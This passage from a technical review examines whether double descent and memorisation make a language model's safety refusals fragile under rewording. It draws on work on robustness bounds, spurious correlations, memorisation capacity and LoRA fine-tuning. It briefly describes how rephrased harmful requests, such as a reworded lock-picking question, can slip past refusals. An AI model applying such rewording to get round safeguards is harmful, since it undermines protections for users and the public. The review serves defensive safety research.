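Somepalli and colleagues also trained each network more than once. Two runs' predictions for the blends agreed least at the threshold, and agreed well at much smaller and larger widths. This is good evidence for prediction 4, that runs with different random seeds differ most at the peak. With clean labels, the researchers still found a small rise in fragmentation and a small drop in agreement, but these were too weak to produce a peak in test error.

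Somepalli and colleagues conclude that most of the extra errors at the peak come from needless fluctuations away from the mislabelled images. The areas around those images, where a network has to give the wrong answer in order to fit them, are a less likely source because, past the threshold, they grew while test error fell. By analogy, a few bad labels in a safety dataset could make a model's refusals erratic at the threshold, even on prompts unrelated to those labels.

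### How much capacity does smoothness take?

The experiments measured average sensitivity. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a result about the worst case. They study a model's Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio anywhere between a change in the output and the change in the input that produced it. For n examples with d input dimensions and a model with p parameters, the constant must be at least about

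(ε/σ) × √(nd/p)

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here σ² is again the noise variance, and ε is how far the average squared training error falls below it. The result needs four assumptions:

- **Noisy targets:** σ² is greater than zero.
- **A fit below the noise level:** ε is greater than zero, so the model has fitted some of the noise.
- **Isoperimetry:** any function that changes slowly is nearly constant over almost all inputs. This holds for high-dimensional Gaussian data, for example, and mixtures of such distributions also qualify.
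- **Well-behaved parameters:** they have limited size, and a small change to them has a limited effect on the output.

In the proof, isoperimetry makes a single function with Lipschitz constant L nearly constant over most inputs, so its chance of matching n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ meaningfully different functions. For any of them to fit the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², and rearranging gives the bound. Mathematicians are still working on the conditions under which the bound holds. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes the limit on the weights for two-layer networks, and *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) covers another family of input distributions.

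Fitting n examples in d dimensions takes about n parameters, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd. With 10,000 examples in 100 dimensions, √(nd/p) is 10 for a model with 10,000 parameters and falls to 1 only at a million parameters. Worst-case sensitivity could therefore stay high in models well past the size at which ordinary test error falls. This counts against prediction 3, that the gap shrinks again beyond the peak, at least when a user keeps trying new wordings until one works.

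The bound is less informative about a typical rewording. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a model can fit the data while its average squared sensitivity is exponentially small. The bound is also only a minimum, so a model with nd parameters may still be very sensitive. It doesn't apply if a developer stops training once the error reaches the noise level. For prompts, even choosing d would involve guesswork.

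Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with experiments on 60,000 handwritten digits, in a discussion they call highly speculative. In those experiments, accuracy under adversarial changes (ones chosen to cause errors) jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. Their law suggests that a smooth fit needs 1 to 10 million parameters. One parameter per example would be 60,000, which is fewer than any of these counts.

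### When extra capacity helps and when it hurts

Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that capacity can help with larger input changes too. Their model passes each input through many random features and uses the minimum-norm fit. At test time, they add a displacement to each input that must be independent of the input but can be comparable in size to the input's own variation.

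As the number of training examples grows, the in-distribution excess error goes to zero, but the error on displaced inputs stays above a fixed level. Part of that remaining error is proportional to the input dimension divided by the number of random features, so adding features reduces it. Averaging several independently trained models has a similar effect. The model stores the noise from each training example in directions nearly perpendicular to those of other examples, and a random displacement rarely lines up with these directions, especially when there are more features.

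This supports prediction 3 for random shifts. But the theorem can't show whether the error peaks at the threshold, because it covers only models far past it. It does show that a model can have almost no in-distribution excess error and still do badly under a shift. Hao and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work showing that extra capacity makes similar models more vulnerable to adversarial changes. Those changes depend on the input and can exploit those stored directions.

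In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found that extra capacity hurt performance. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in most of the training data but that the model shouldn't learn. In one dataset, most waterbirds appeared in front of water and most landbirds in front of land. In another, of celebrity photos, hair colour was correlated with gender. The researchers gave extra weight in training to the rare groups, such as waterbirds on land, and measured error on whichever group did worst.

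| Dataset | Best small model, worst-group test error | Models with zero training error, worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrity photos | 25.6% | over 60% at large widths |
| Birds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |

In both datasets, larger models had lower average test error, so someone choosing by that average alone would have picked the models that did worst on the rare groups.

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by a tendency to memorise as few examples as possible. A large model can classify birds by their background and memorise the few exceptions. A small model can't memorise them, and they carry extra weight in training, so it has to use the bird itself to keep its loss low. In simulations, extra capacity did harm only if the majority group was large enough and the misleading feature informative enough, and it helped when the groups were balanced. Training on a balanced subset with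 3.4% of the celebrity photos cut a large model's worst-group error to 15.1%.

The two sets of results are compatible because Hao and colleagues study a displacement unrelated to anything the model relies on, whereas a waterbird on land breaks the correlation the model has learned to use.

The refusal triggers that Xue and colleagues describe could be correlations of this kind. If a few harmful training prompts lacked the usual trigger, a large model could memorise those exceptions and rely on the trigger for the rest. The gap would then widen past the threshold instead of shrinking. However, the threshold may make little difference if developers don't give extra weight to unusual phrasings. In the experiments, models of every size had high worst-group error when rare groups were given no extra weight.

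*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves a trade-off between a model's reliance on a spurious feature and its test loss, which implies that relying on the feature can improve in-distribution performance. This is one reason tuning on prompts like those in the training set may not narrow the paraphrase gap.

### Nearly equal test scores, very different behaviour

Language models with nearly identical test scores can also perform very differently under a shift. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run started from the same pretrained weights and lasted three epochs, and only the final classifier's starting weights and the order of the training examples varied.

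On new examples made in the same way as the training data, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested the models on sentence pairs designed to catch those that rely on shared words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, with an average of 19%.

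Test error couldn't have predicted which of these models would cope with the swapped sentences. Closeness to the threshold doesn't look like a good explanation either, although McCoy and colleagues didn't vary capacity to check. On average, a pair of their models gave the same label to 93.1% of the in-distribution examples. If the models had been at a noisy threshold, they would probably have disagreed more on those examples too.

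McCoy and colleagues suggest instead that training can reach many different solutions that fit the data equally well, and that which one it reaches depends on chance. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later evidence for this. The models that used sentence structure and the ones that relied on shared words lie in separate basins, which are low-loss regions of the possible weights. They appear to have learned different strategies rather than noisier or cleaner versions of the same one.

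This also makes prediction 4 weaker as a test of the hypothesis. Differences between seeds may be largest at the threshold in image networks, but they have other causes in fine-tuning. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on one task. The standard deviation of the test error was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. A developer couldn't conclude from large differences between seeds alone that the model was near its threshold.

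### Which kind of change is a paraphrase?

It could be either, depending on the training prompts. If those prompts already use varied vocabulary, replacing a word with a synonym is close to a small random change. The results on linear regression and image networks are most relevant to this case, although removing minor details from a picture is a much smaller change than rewriting a sentence.

The evidence that sensitivity peaks at the threshold is weakest for paraphrases like the lock-picking one in the introduction, which drops the phrase "pick the lock", replaces a direct question with an instruction and adds an innocent-sounding explanation. If most of the training prompts are blunt questions with alarming verbs, rewrites like this all move away from the training data in the same direction, which makes them more like waterbirds on land. They are probably also the rewordings that matter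 most for safety, because people who want a harmful answer don't rephrase their requests at random.

Experimenters could find out whether the failures are random or systematic by fine-tuning several copies of a model with different seeds. If the failures are random, the copies should fail on different paraphrases, and a majority vote should prevent many of the failures. If five copies each failed independently on 29% of rewordings, the vote would fail on only 15%. If the failures are systematic, the copies will tend to fail on the same paraphrases, and voting will prevent few failures. McCoy and colleagues found both patterns in their sentence pairs. Accuracy on swapped subjects and objects depended heavily on the seed, but on passive sentences, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", none of the 100 models scored above 4%.

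## Do large language models show the peak during pretraining?

Large language models usually don't show the peak during pretraining. In most published studies, a model's loss on new text keeps falling as the model grows. Developers train on far more text than a model could memorise, and use most of it only once or a few times. Pretraining therefore stays far below the interpolation threshold, where the model has too little capacity to fit its data. The peak does appear in small experiments and when researchers train models on the same text repeatedly.

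### Why scaling curves have no peak

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's test loss from its size and the amount of training text. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, give a standard form:

L(N, D) = L₀ + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. L₀ is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, and the other constants are positive. Both fractions shrink as N and D grow, so this formula can't produce a peak.

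The formula itself is therefore poor evidence that peaks don't occur. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, saw double descent in some of their training runs. They left most of those runs out when they fitted their own scaling law, because they had assumed that extra passes over the data never raise the loss.

The measured losses are better evidence. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Alan Jeffares and Mihaela van der Schaar point out that double descent generally doesn't appear in the best-known scaling studies of language models, or in a similar study of image models. They suggest that regularisation and early stopping may explain its absence.

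A simpler explanation for the lack of a peak in pretraining is that, during a single pass, every passage is new to the model. The training loss is therefore effectively a test loss, and memorising a passage can't lower it. The model's effective complexity is then tiny, however many parameters it has. Scaling studies also tend to give bigger models more text, often about 20 tokens per parameter, so the ratio of data to capacity barely changes as models grow.

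Jeffares and van der Schaar would use double descent as an extreme case in which a general theory of deep learning might fail, rather than explain it for its own sake. Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that such a theory has existed for decades. It bounds a model's error on new data by its training error plus a term that grows with the model's compressed file size and shrinks with more training data. A very large model can have both a low training error and a small compressed size if training favors simple solutions without ruling out complicated ones, which Wilson calls a soft inductive bias.

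So they disagree less about double descent than about how much remains to be explained. Neither view gives a developer reason to expect the peak in pretraining. Wilson also notes that large language models often aren't overparameterised. The part of his explanation about choosing between many exact fits doesn't apply to those models.

### How much a language model can memorise

We need to measure a model's capacity and its training data in the same units to work out how far pretraining is from the threshold. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures both in bits.

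They define unintended memorisation as the information a model holds about its particular training set, beyond what it knows about the general source of the data. Repeating a training example doesn't prove this kind of memorisation, because a model that can do arithmetic may correctly answer a sum it never saw. They therefore compare the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge.

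The comparison measures how well each model compresses a passage. If a model gives the passage probability p, an ideal code based on that model needs −log₂ p bits to store it. The unintended memorisation of the passage is the number of bits the trained model saves compared with the reference model. If the reference model needs 200 bits and the trained model needs 150, the trained model has memorised 50 bits. If the trained model needs more than 200, it has memorised none.

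To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it held 704 bits. The models used the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and had 100,000 to 20 million parameters. They memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the number of memorised bits rose and then levelled off. Morris and colleagues take this plateau to be the model's capacity. One model with 6.9 million parameters memorised at most about 25 million bits, or roughly 36,000 strings.

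The researchers estimate that the models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. Individual models ranged from 2.9 to 3.9 when each parameter was stored in 16 bits. Moving to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8, so most of the added storage did not increase memorisation. The estimate is a lower bound because training may not find the weights that store the most.

The researchers then trained similar models on web text with duplicates removed. Loss on new text rose as the dataset's size approached the model's capacity, and fell quickly once the dataset exceeded it. They suggest that a model that can no longer store each passage separately has to share information between passages, which leads it to generalise.

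The same peak appeared with random strings. No model can learn to predict those, so the loss presumably fell only because the model stopped making confident wrong guesses. A falling test loss alone therefore doesn't show that a model has learned general rules.

### Which side of the threshold is pretraining on?

Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, or about 7 terabytes by their estimate. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could memorise 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. The training text is about 1,900 times larger.

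Seven terabytes is only 3.7 bits per token, which is closer to the size of compressed text than of plain text. Muennighoff and colleagues put 11 trillion tokens at over 30 terabytes, and at that rate 15 trillion would take more than 40. The compressed size is the fairer comparison because capacity measures information, and plain text is highly redundant.

A model that can store 3.6 bits per parameter, trained on text containing 3.7 bits per token, reaches the threshold at about one token per parameter. The usual 20 tokens per parameter is far past that, and the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on almost 1,900. It would have needed about 16 trillion parameters to hold all of its training text. Pretraining is therefore deep in the underparameterised region of double descent, where a bigger model does better because it can capture more of the real patterns in the text.

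Even this understates the distance, because filling a model's capacity takes a great deal of repetition. In the random-string experiments, a million training steps meant that a model with 36,000 strings saw each one about 57,000 times. With 8 million strings it saw each about 250 times, and by the end it had memorised only a little over half of what it could hold. A pretraining run with a handful of passes would get nowhere near 3.6 bits per parameter of unintended memorisation. (Refusal datasets are vastly smaller than pretraining datasets, and a later section applies the same estimate to them.)

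### Ordinary text is noisy

Pretraining data have no label noise, because the target is always the word that really came next, but this is a weak explanation for the missing peak. Label noise matters for double descent because a model can fit it only by memorising, and much of ordinary text has the same property. After "The train to Leeds leaves at", many times of day are possible. The training document contains one of them, and the model can't infer which from general knowledge of English or railways.

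The constant L₀ in the scaling law estimates how much of this unpredictability there is. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) fitted a law to six small models trained on educational web pages and got a floor of about 3.4 bits per token, equivalent to the uncertainty of a choice between about 11 equally likely tokens. The figure is rough because it is based on only six models, but it isn't close to zero.

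So pretraining has plenty of noise, but the volume of data and the small number of passes keep it away from the peak. The earlier regression formula gives a sense of how much this matters, though only by analogy, because language models aren't linear regressions. If we replace γ with the ratio of capacity to data, the 8-billion-parameter model has a γ of about 1/1,900, and noise adds an error equal to only 0.05% of the noise variance.

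The unpredictable parts of text do seem to matter once a model trains on the same text many times. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) reports that the damage from repeated passes depends on how predictable each token is.

### When repeated text brings the peak back

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on mostly unique text plus a small part repeated many times. Test loss showed double descent, peaking near the point where training loss on the repeated part approached zero. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made an 800-million-parameter model perform about as well as one half its size. The researchers suspected that the repeated text was small enough to memorise but large enough to use up much of the model's capacity.

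Chudnovsky and colleagues repeated this work with more recent training methods. In every run, 10% of the training tokens came from repeated documents, ranging from many documents repeated a few times to a few documents repeated thousands of times. Loss on new text was highest between these extremes, at 1.0% to 4.2% above that of a model trained without repetition. In the worst case, the largest model, with 344 million parameters, did only as well as a model trained on unique text with 67% of the computing power.

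The table shows where the peak fell for the smallest and largest models. The last column uses the estimates of 3.6 bits per parameter and 3.7 bits per token.

| Parameters | Repeats at the peak | Size of the repeated text | Share of the model's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 million | about 1,400 | about 50,000 tokens | 0.15% |
| 344 million | about 155 | about 4.5 million tokens | 1.3% |

If the peak came where the repeated text filled the model's capacity, the last column would be near 100%. Some shortfall is unsurprising, because the model also has to learn from the other 90% of its data, and a few hundred repeats may not be enough to store a passage fully. But a developer using the bits-per-parameter estimate to locate this peak would have been wrong by a factor of about 75 for the larger model and several hundred for the smaller one.

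Chudnovsky and colleagues also produced the peak in linear regression with no noise in the labels. Their model lacked some of the features that determined the labels, and the effect of those missing features acted as noise, as discussed earlier. Across r different examples, the resulting errors partly cancel, so their combined variance grows in proportion to r. Across r copies of one example, the error is identical each time, so the variance grows with r². A few copies therefore do little harm. With a huge number of copies, the model fits the repeated examples exactly, which also does little harm if there aren't many of them. The damage is greatest in between, when the repeated examples have a lot of influence and are too numerous to fit without substantially affecting the rest of the model.

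In both the regression and the language models, the peak came from one small part of the training set, while the model was far from fitting the whole set. This is probably the most encouraging result in the pretraining literature for the refusal hypothesis, since developers often mix a small number of refusals into a much larger dataset. But Chudnovsky and colleagues measured loss on unrelated documents, not on reworded versions of the repeated ones, which would be closer to the paraphrase gap.

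Muennighoff and colleagues found that repeating the entire dataset, by contrast, was almost as good as training on new text for up to four passes. The final loss of their model with 8.7 billion parameters was only 0.5% higher after four passes over a quarter of the data than after one pass over all of it. Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, put the limit at about five passes and found that it rises with dataset size.

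Muennighoff and colleagues saw double descent over training time when they used far more passes. They trained models with 14, 44 and 83 million parameters on 100 million tokens, and the loss of all three rose at about 200 passes and later fell again. By the bits-per-parameter estimate, the largest could store about four fifths of the text and the smallest about a seventh. Their similar behavior despite this difference is another reason to doubt that a capacity estimate alone can locate a peak.

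Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, found the lowest loss on new text much earlier, after 9 to 14 passes over datasets of 10 to 100 million tokens. That loss then rose while training loss kept falling, and larger models reached their best point sooner. They describe this as a U shape and don't report a second descent, so the rise could be ordinary overfitting.

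Averaging the predictions of several models reduced the late rise. Four models together beat a single model twice as wide that used the same computing power. Prediction 4 implies this result near a peak, but averaging can also help with ordinary overfitting. In Yang and colleagues' simplified theory, the variation between models at the threshold keeps growing in proportion to the square root of training time, even with noiseless targets, but it stops growing away from the threshold. They didn't establish that their language models were at the threshold.

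Developers now repeat data more than they used to. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (Zuo, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) notes that OLMo 3's developers allowed four to seven passes over some sources, and that Phi-4's reported gains from up to 12 passes over synthetic text. Even 12 passes is far short of 200. The spacing between repeats also matters, because models forget. Zuo and colleagues found that a model with 100 million parameters lost most of its advantage on a passage it had already seen after training on another 1 to 5 billion tokens. When 4 billion tokens separated the repeats, the loss fell as quickly as it did with new text. A few passes over a large dataset may therefore not produce an exact fit.

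### When does memorising come before generalising?

Davies and colleagues linked double descent to grokking, or delayed generalisation. If refusals followed the grokking pattern, a model might at first decline only the wordings it had seen, then learn to decline paraphrases with more training.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) tested whether grokking occurs whenever a model has enough capacity to memorise its data. Song and Ye trained small transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a chosen prime. They trained each model on half of all possible problems and tested it on the rest.

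The smallest models neither memorised nor generalised. Somewhat larger models learned to do both at the same time, even when they had more than enough capacity to memorise the answers. Models consistently memorised first and generalised later only above a still larger size.

Song and Ye explain this as a race between memorising and generalising. They measured how long each model took to generalise, and how long a model of the same size took to memorise an equivalent amount of random data. As models grew, both times fell, but memorising time fell more steeply at first. Memorising took about 3,100 passes when the data filled half of a model's capacity, and about 37 when they filled a tenth. Grokking began at roughly the size where memorising became faster than generalising. Across ten primes, the order of the predicted sizes matched the observed order almost perfectly, although the predictions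 were typically about 48% too high. The crossing point also provided information that capacity alone didn't.

These models stored only about 0.8 bits per parameter, compared with the 3.6 that Morris and colleagues estimated. Part of the difference may come from the task, since Song and Ye counted only information about the answers. Either way, developers can't safely assume that the 3.6 figure holds for a new kind of training.

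It is uncertain whether grokking matters for real language models. Jeffares and van der Schaar note that it mostly occurs on small, artificial datasets and that attempts to find the standard form in realistic settings have failed. But Zuo and colleagues saw some models improve a second time on mathematics problems after very long training, and suggest that this might be related to grokking.

For refusals, whether a model memorises the training prompts or learns the general rule first matters more than the exact sizes. A large pretrained model has more than enough capacity to memorise a few thousand harmful prompts, but it may also learn the rule quickly because it already represents much of what the prompts mean. We can't tell from spare capacity alone which will happen first. Song and Ye trained every model from scratch, so we can't settle the question for fine-tuning from their timings.

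## Does the peak return when a pretrained model is fine-tuned?

The peak can return during fine-tuning. In the clearest experiment so far, a language model with 7 billion parameters went through double descent while learning to classify 5,000 news items, a fifth of them mislabelled. With clean labels, fine-tuned models usually show little or no peak. Models trained to write long answers instead of choosing labels often perform best around when they have memorised their training data.

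### How fine-tuning differs from pretraining

A fine-tuning dataset may hold only a few thousand examples, and developers often train on it several times, so the model can come to fit it exactly. Dataset size and the number of passes vary a lot. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, note that OLMo 3's developers made two passes over more than 2 million examples, while LIMO's developers made 15 passes over a curated set of reasoning problems.

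Fine-tuning also starts from a model that already has useful features. Ma shows how this changes the error curve in a linear model with n examples, p features and noise variance σ². Training starts from weights close to the true ones, and D is the squared distance between the two. Training can change the weights only along k random directions, where k stands in for the LoRA rank. For k below n − 1, the expected excess error is

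v + (σ² + v) × k/(n − k − 1), with v = D(1 − k/p)

Here v is the part of the starting error that lies outside the trainable directions, which acts as noise in the same way as missing features do. If there are more features than examples, each added direction raises the error, so the best model short of the threshold is the one that changes least. The error still blows up as k approaches n, so a good start doesn't remove the peak. With all p directions trainable, the error is

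D(1 − n/p) + σ² × n/(p − n − 1)

Ma used 2,000 features, 200 examples and a noise variance of 1. With these values, training every direction removes a tenth of the starting error but adds 0.11 from fitting the noise, however small the starting error is. If D is 4, the error falls from 4 to 3.71, so the second descent ends in a better model than the pretrained one. If D is 0.25, the error rises from 0.25 to 0.34, and the developer would have done better to keep the pretrained weights.

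### When transfer learning shows a peak

Dar, Luzi and Baraniuk (2022), in *Frozen Overparameterization*, looked for double descent in image classifiers pretrained on one set of images and fine-tuned on another. They used three network designs and kept the pretraining labels clean. They fine-tuned for 8,000 passes over the data at a low, constant learning rate, which gave any peak time to appear.

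With 20% of the new labels wrong, test error showed double descent during training if the new dataset was large enough. The peak was less likely with very few examples, such as under ten per class. In some cases where the pretrained network had no peak, the same network trained from scratch on the same examples did. Pretraining therefore acted as regularisation, most strongly on small datasets. More pretraining data often delayed the point where the network fit the new training data exactly, and sometimes lowered the peak. Label noise wasn't necessary, because two of the three designs showed double descent on some clean datasets.

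Dar and colleagues also froze different numbers of layers, which limits how much a network can fit, much as a low LoRA rank does. When only the final layer was trainable, the networks stayed well short of an exact fit on the larger datasets and had no peak during training. In a vision transformer, unfreezing one more block brought the network to the threshold and raised its test error, and unfreezing further blocks lowered the error again. The network past the peak did at least as well as the one with only its final layer trainable when there were 640 examples, but not when there were 4,000.

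Language models seem to get a similar buffer from pretraining. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) reports that when BERT was trained on partly wrong labels, its performance improved at first, then changed little during a long settling phase. Only after that phase did it memorise the wrong labels and get worse on held-out examples. A pretrained image network started memorising at once. If a developer stops training during the settling phase, the model never reaches the threshold, and the exact stopping point matters little.

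### A language model that shows the peak

Ma fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, to classify news by topic, using different LoRA ranks. The training set had 5,000 items, 20% of them labeled with the wrong topic. Training made 20 passes over the data and changed the attention layers in the model's last six blocks and a new final layer. The table gives averages over three seeds. Test loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct topic.

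| LoRA rank | Training accuracy | Test loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.7% | 0.483 | 85.8% |
| 8 | 89.8% | 0.502 | 83.3% |
| 64 | 100% | 0.538 | 83.0% |
| 448 | 100% | 0.480 | 86.0% |
| 1,792 | 100% | 0.438 | 87.8% |
| No LoRA (same layers trained directly) | 100% | 0.422 | 87.2% |

The rank-1 model scored about 80% on the training set, which is what a model would score if it learned the true topics and ignored the wrong labels. By rank 64 the model had fitted every wrong label, and its test loss was the highest of any rank tested. At rank 448 the loss had fallen slightly below its rank-1 level, and it kept falling through rank 1,792. This is double descent in a fairly large language model, and it occurs as the rank increases, which is a setting developers can easily change.

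The effect is modest, however. Accuracy at the peak was 2.8 percentage points lower than at rank 1, and the loss implies that the typical probability of the correct topic fell from about 62% to 58%. The peak's location is also uncertain, because Ma tested no ranks between 8 and 64, or between 64 and 448.

The second descent also required training many weights. At about rank 1,075, LoRA trains as many weights as direct training of the same layers. No rank had a test loss as low as direct training, although rank 1,792 was slightly more accurate. At rank 3,584, the highest tested, the loss had risen again to 0.455. Many practitioners use ranks between 8 and 128, which in this experiment were on the climb or near the peak. Lowering the rank to 1 or training the layers directly would have given better results.

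In a smaller test with GPT-2 on the same news task, Ma saw test loss rise with no second descent. Loss rose from 0.459 at rank 8 to 0.750 at rank 768, and test accuracy fell from 89% to 81%. Rank 768 was the only rank at which training accuracy reached 99%. It is also the point at which LoRA can express any change to those layers, so most developers would have no reason to go higher and would see only a model that gets worse as its capacity grows.

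### Three landmarks at three different ranks

In the image experiment described in the introduction, Ma's DeiT-Tiny model reached its measured threshold at rank 24 and its highest test loss at rank 64. A simple parameter count puts the threshold at rank 0.

The parameter count fails because each class's score depends on only 193 of the new final layer's weights, one for each of the 192 features the frozen model uses to describe a picture, plus a constant. The layer has a separate set of 193 weights for each of the 100 classes, but 193 is far too few to fit 5,000 partly random labels. Training this layer alone gave a training accuracy of 67%.

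Belkin and colleagues' method multiplies the number of examples by the number of classes, which gives a threshold of 500,000 parameters here. Each extra rank adds 4,608 weights, so the model would reach that count at about rank 104. This is closer to the measured threshold but still more than four times too high.

Part of the lag between the threshold and the peak may come from the difference between accuracy and loss. A model fits a training label once it ranks that label first, but it can keep growing more confident in the wrong labels, which raises its loss on new pictures. Test accuracy was lowest at rank 32, nearer the threshold, though it hardly changed between ranks 24 and 64. A peak in the paraphrase gap, which depends on refusal rates, not loss, might also be nearer the threshold. But overconfidence explains little of the peak's height, since 83% of the rise in loss remained when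 Ma rescaled the model's confidence using separate, correctly labelled pictures.

The peak also moved with training time. With 20 passes over the data, the loss simply rose with rank, because the low-rank models had not yet fitted their labels. With 40 passes the peak was at rank 64, and with 80 it was at rank 32. Nakkiran and colleagues' idea of effective model complexity predicts this shift. A warning based on rank alone would therefore be wrong if the developer changed the number of passes.

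But more training did not produce a second descent. At rank 64 the test loss rose from 2.10 after 40 passes to 2.35 after 80 and 2.68 after 160. The second descent in Kubo and colleagues' image networks began only after thousands of passes, so 160 may be too few to rule one out, though few developers would fine-tune for even that long.

At rank 768, four times the rank at which LoRA can express any change to these layers, the loss had fallen by only 28% of its earlier rise. Pretraining seems to limit the rise, as the work of Dar and colleagues would suggest. When Ma replaced the pretrained weights in the adapted layers with random ones, the loss rose by 0.76 between ranks 4 and 64, compared with 0.46 with the pretrained weights.

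### What clean labels and checkpoint selection change

With correct labels, DeiT-Tiny had no peak in the tested range and its accuracy barely changed.

| LoRA rank | Training accuracy, 20% wrong labels | Test loss, 20% wrong labels | Test accuracy, 20% wrong labels | Training accuracy, clean labels | Test loss, clean labels | Test accuracy, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6% | 1.57 | 60.4% | 94.8% | 1.19 | 66.4% |
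| 8 | 88.7% | 1.74 | 57.1% | 99.7% | 1.27 | 65.6% |
| 24 | 99.9% | 2.00 | 53.7% | 100% | 1.41 | 65.1% |
| 64 | 100% | 2.10 | 53.9% | 100% | 1.50 | 65.0% |
| 192 | 100% | 2.07 | 55.4% | 100% | 1.52 | 65.7% |

The clean-label model fitted its training data exactly from about rank 8, so an exact fit alone lowered its accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Its loss rose, but about half of the rise came from overconfidence that rescaling removed. Ma also varied the share of wrong labels from 10% to 60%, and the peak grew steadily with it. Labels with real human errors, about 40% of them wrong, produced a larger rise than artificially making 20% of the labels wrong.

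Other work suggests that peaks over training time also depend on label noise. In *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026), removing the label noise made double descent disappear. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports no such peak in image networks of any tested width when fewer than 2.5% of labels were wrong. With 10% wrong, a clear peak appeared in the wider networks, but the lowest test error came before it, so stopping early gave a lower error than training to the end. The 2.5% figure may not hold for language models, but if a similar one does, a developer who keeps labelling errors to about 1% could probably ignore this kind of peak.

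Choosing carefully among checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) also shrinks the rise. Ma used 1,000 held-out, correctly labelled pictures to pick the learning rate, weight decay and stopping point for each rank. This cut the rise in test loss from 0.53 to 0.16, though loss still rose with rank. The chosen checkpoints came after only 3 to 12 passes, with training accuracies between 67% and 94%, so the selection worked by stopping training before the threshold for an exact fit.

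None of Ma's experiments involved refusals or paraphrases, so applying the results to refusals requires a large extrapolation. Every task was classification, in which the model picks one label from a fixed list, whereas a safety-trained model writes a reply and can refuse in many different words. The test examples also came from the same source as the training examples, so the results are about ordinary test error, which may be the smaller part of the paraphrase gap.

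### Loss can rise while answers stay correct

A model that writes text can have a worse test loss without giving worse answers. In *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks*, Ruan, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems and compared the model after three passes through the data with the same model after ten. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between at each step. On GSM8K, a standard test, the model's perplexity on the reference solutions was 4.5 times as high after ten passes as after three, but it answered 76.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 75.6% after three.

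They call this over-memorisation. Each problem has many valid solutions, but training rewards only the exact tokens of the one in the training data and lowers the probability of every alternative. After enough passes, the model gives the other valid solutions very low probabilities. It can still reach the right answer through the solution it considers most probable, so accuracy holds up.

The memorisation did have a cost, which showed up when the questions or prompts changed:

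- **Distribution shift.** On six other sets of questions, average accuracy fell from 60.2% to 58.1%. About half of that fall came from one set, and accuracy on another rose.
- **Small prompt changes.** The researchers added a neutral opening such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together." Averaged over four openings, the earlier model scored 74.1% and the later one 72.4%. Compared with their scores on the unchanged prompts, the earlier model lost 1.5 points and the later one lost 4.0.

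The second result resembles a paraphrase gap that widens with memorisation. The differences are small and come from a single pair of checkpoints, but they fit the hypothesis that memorised behaviour is more fragile. They also show that accuracy on held-out questions from the training source can miss the problem. When Ruan and colleagues used it to choose a LoRA checkpoint, they got the one from the ninth pass, which scored 67.9% on the shifted questions, compared with 71.3% for the first pass.

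A close fit to the training text would have been a reasonable warning sign here. But the results show no sign of a peak that more training or capacity would remove. Test perplexity was still high after 20 passes at a lower learning rate. It also rose more when the researchers trained a larger share of the weights or used a larger model, whereas in a second descent it would fall with enough capacity. Averaging the weights from the third and tenth passes worked better, raising accuracy to 78.5% on GSM8K and 61.4% on the shifted questions.

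### When memorising the data goes with better answers

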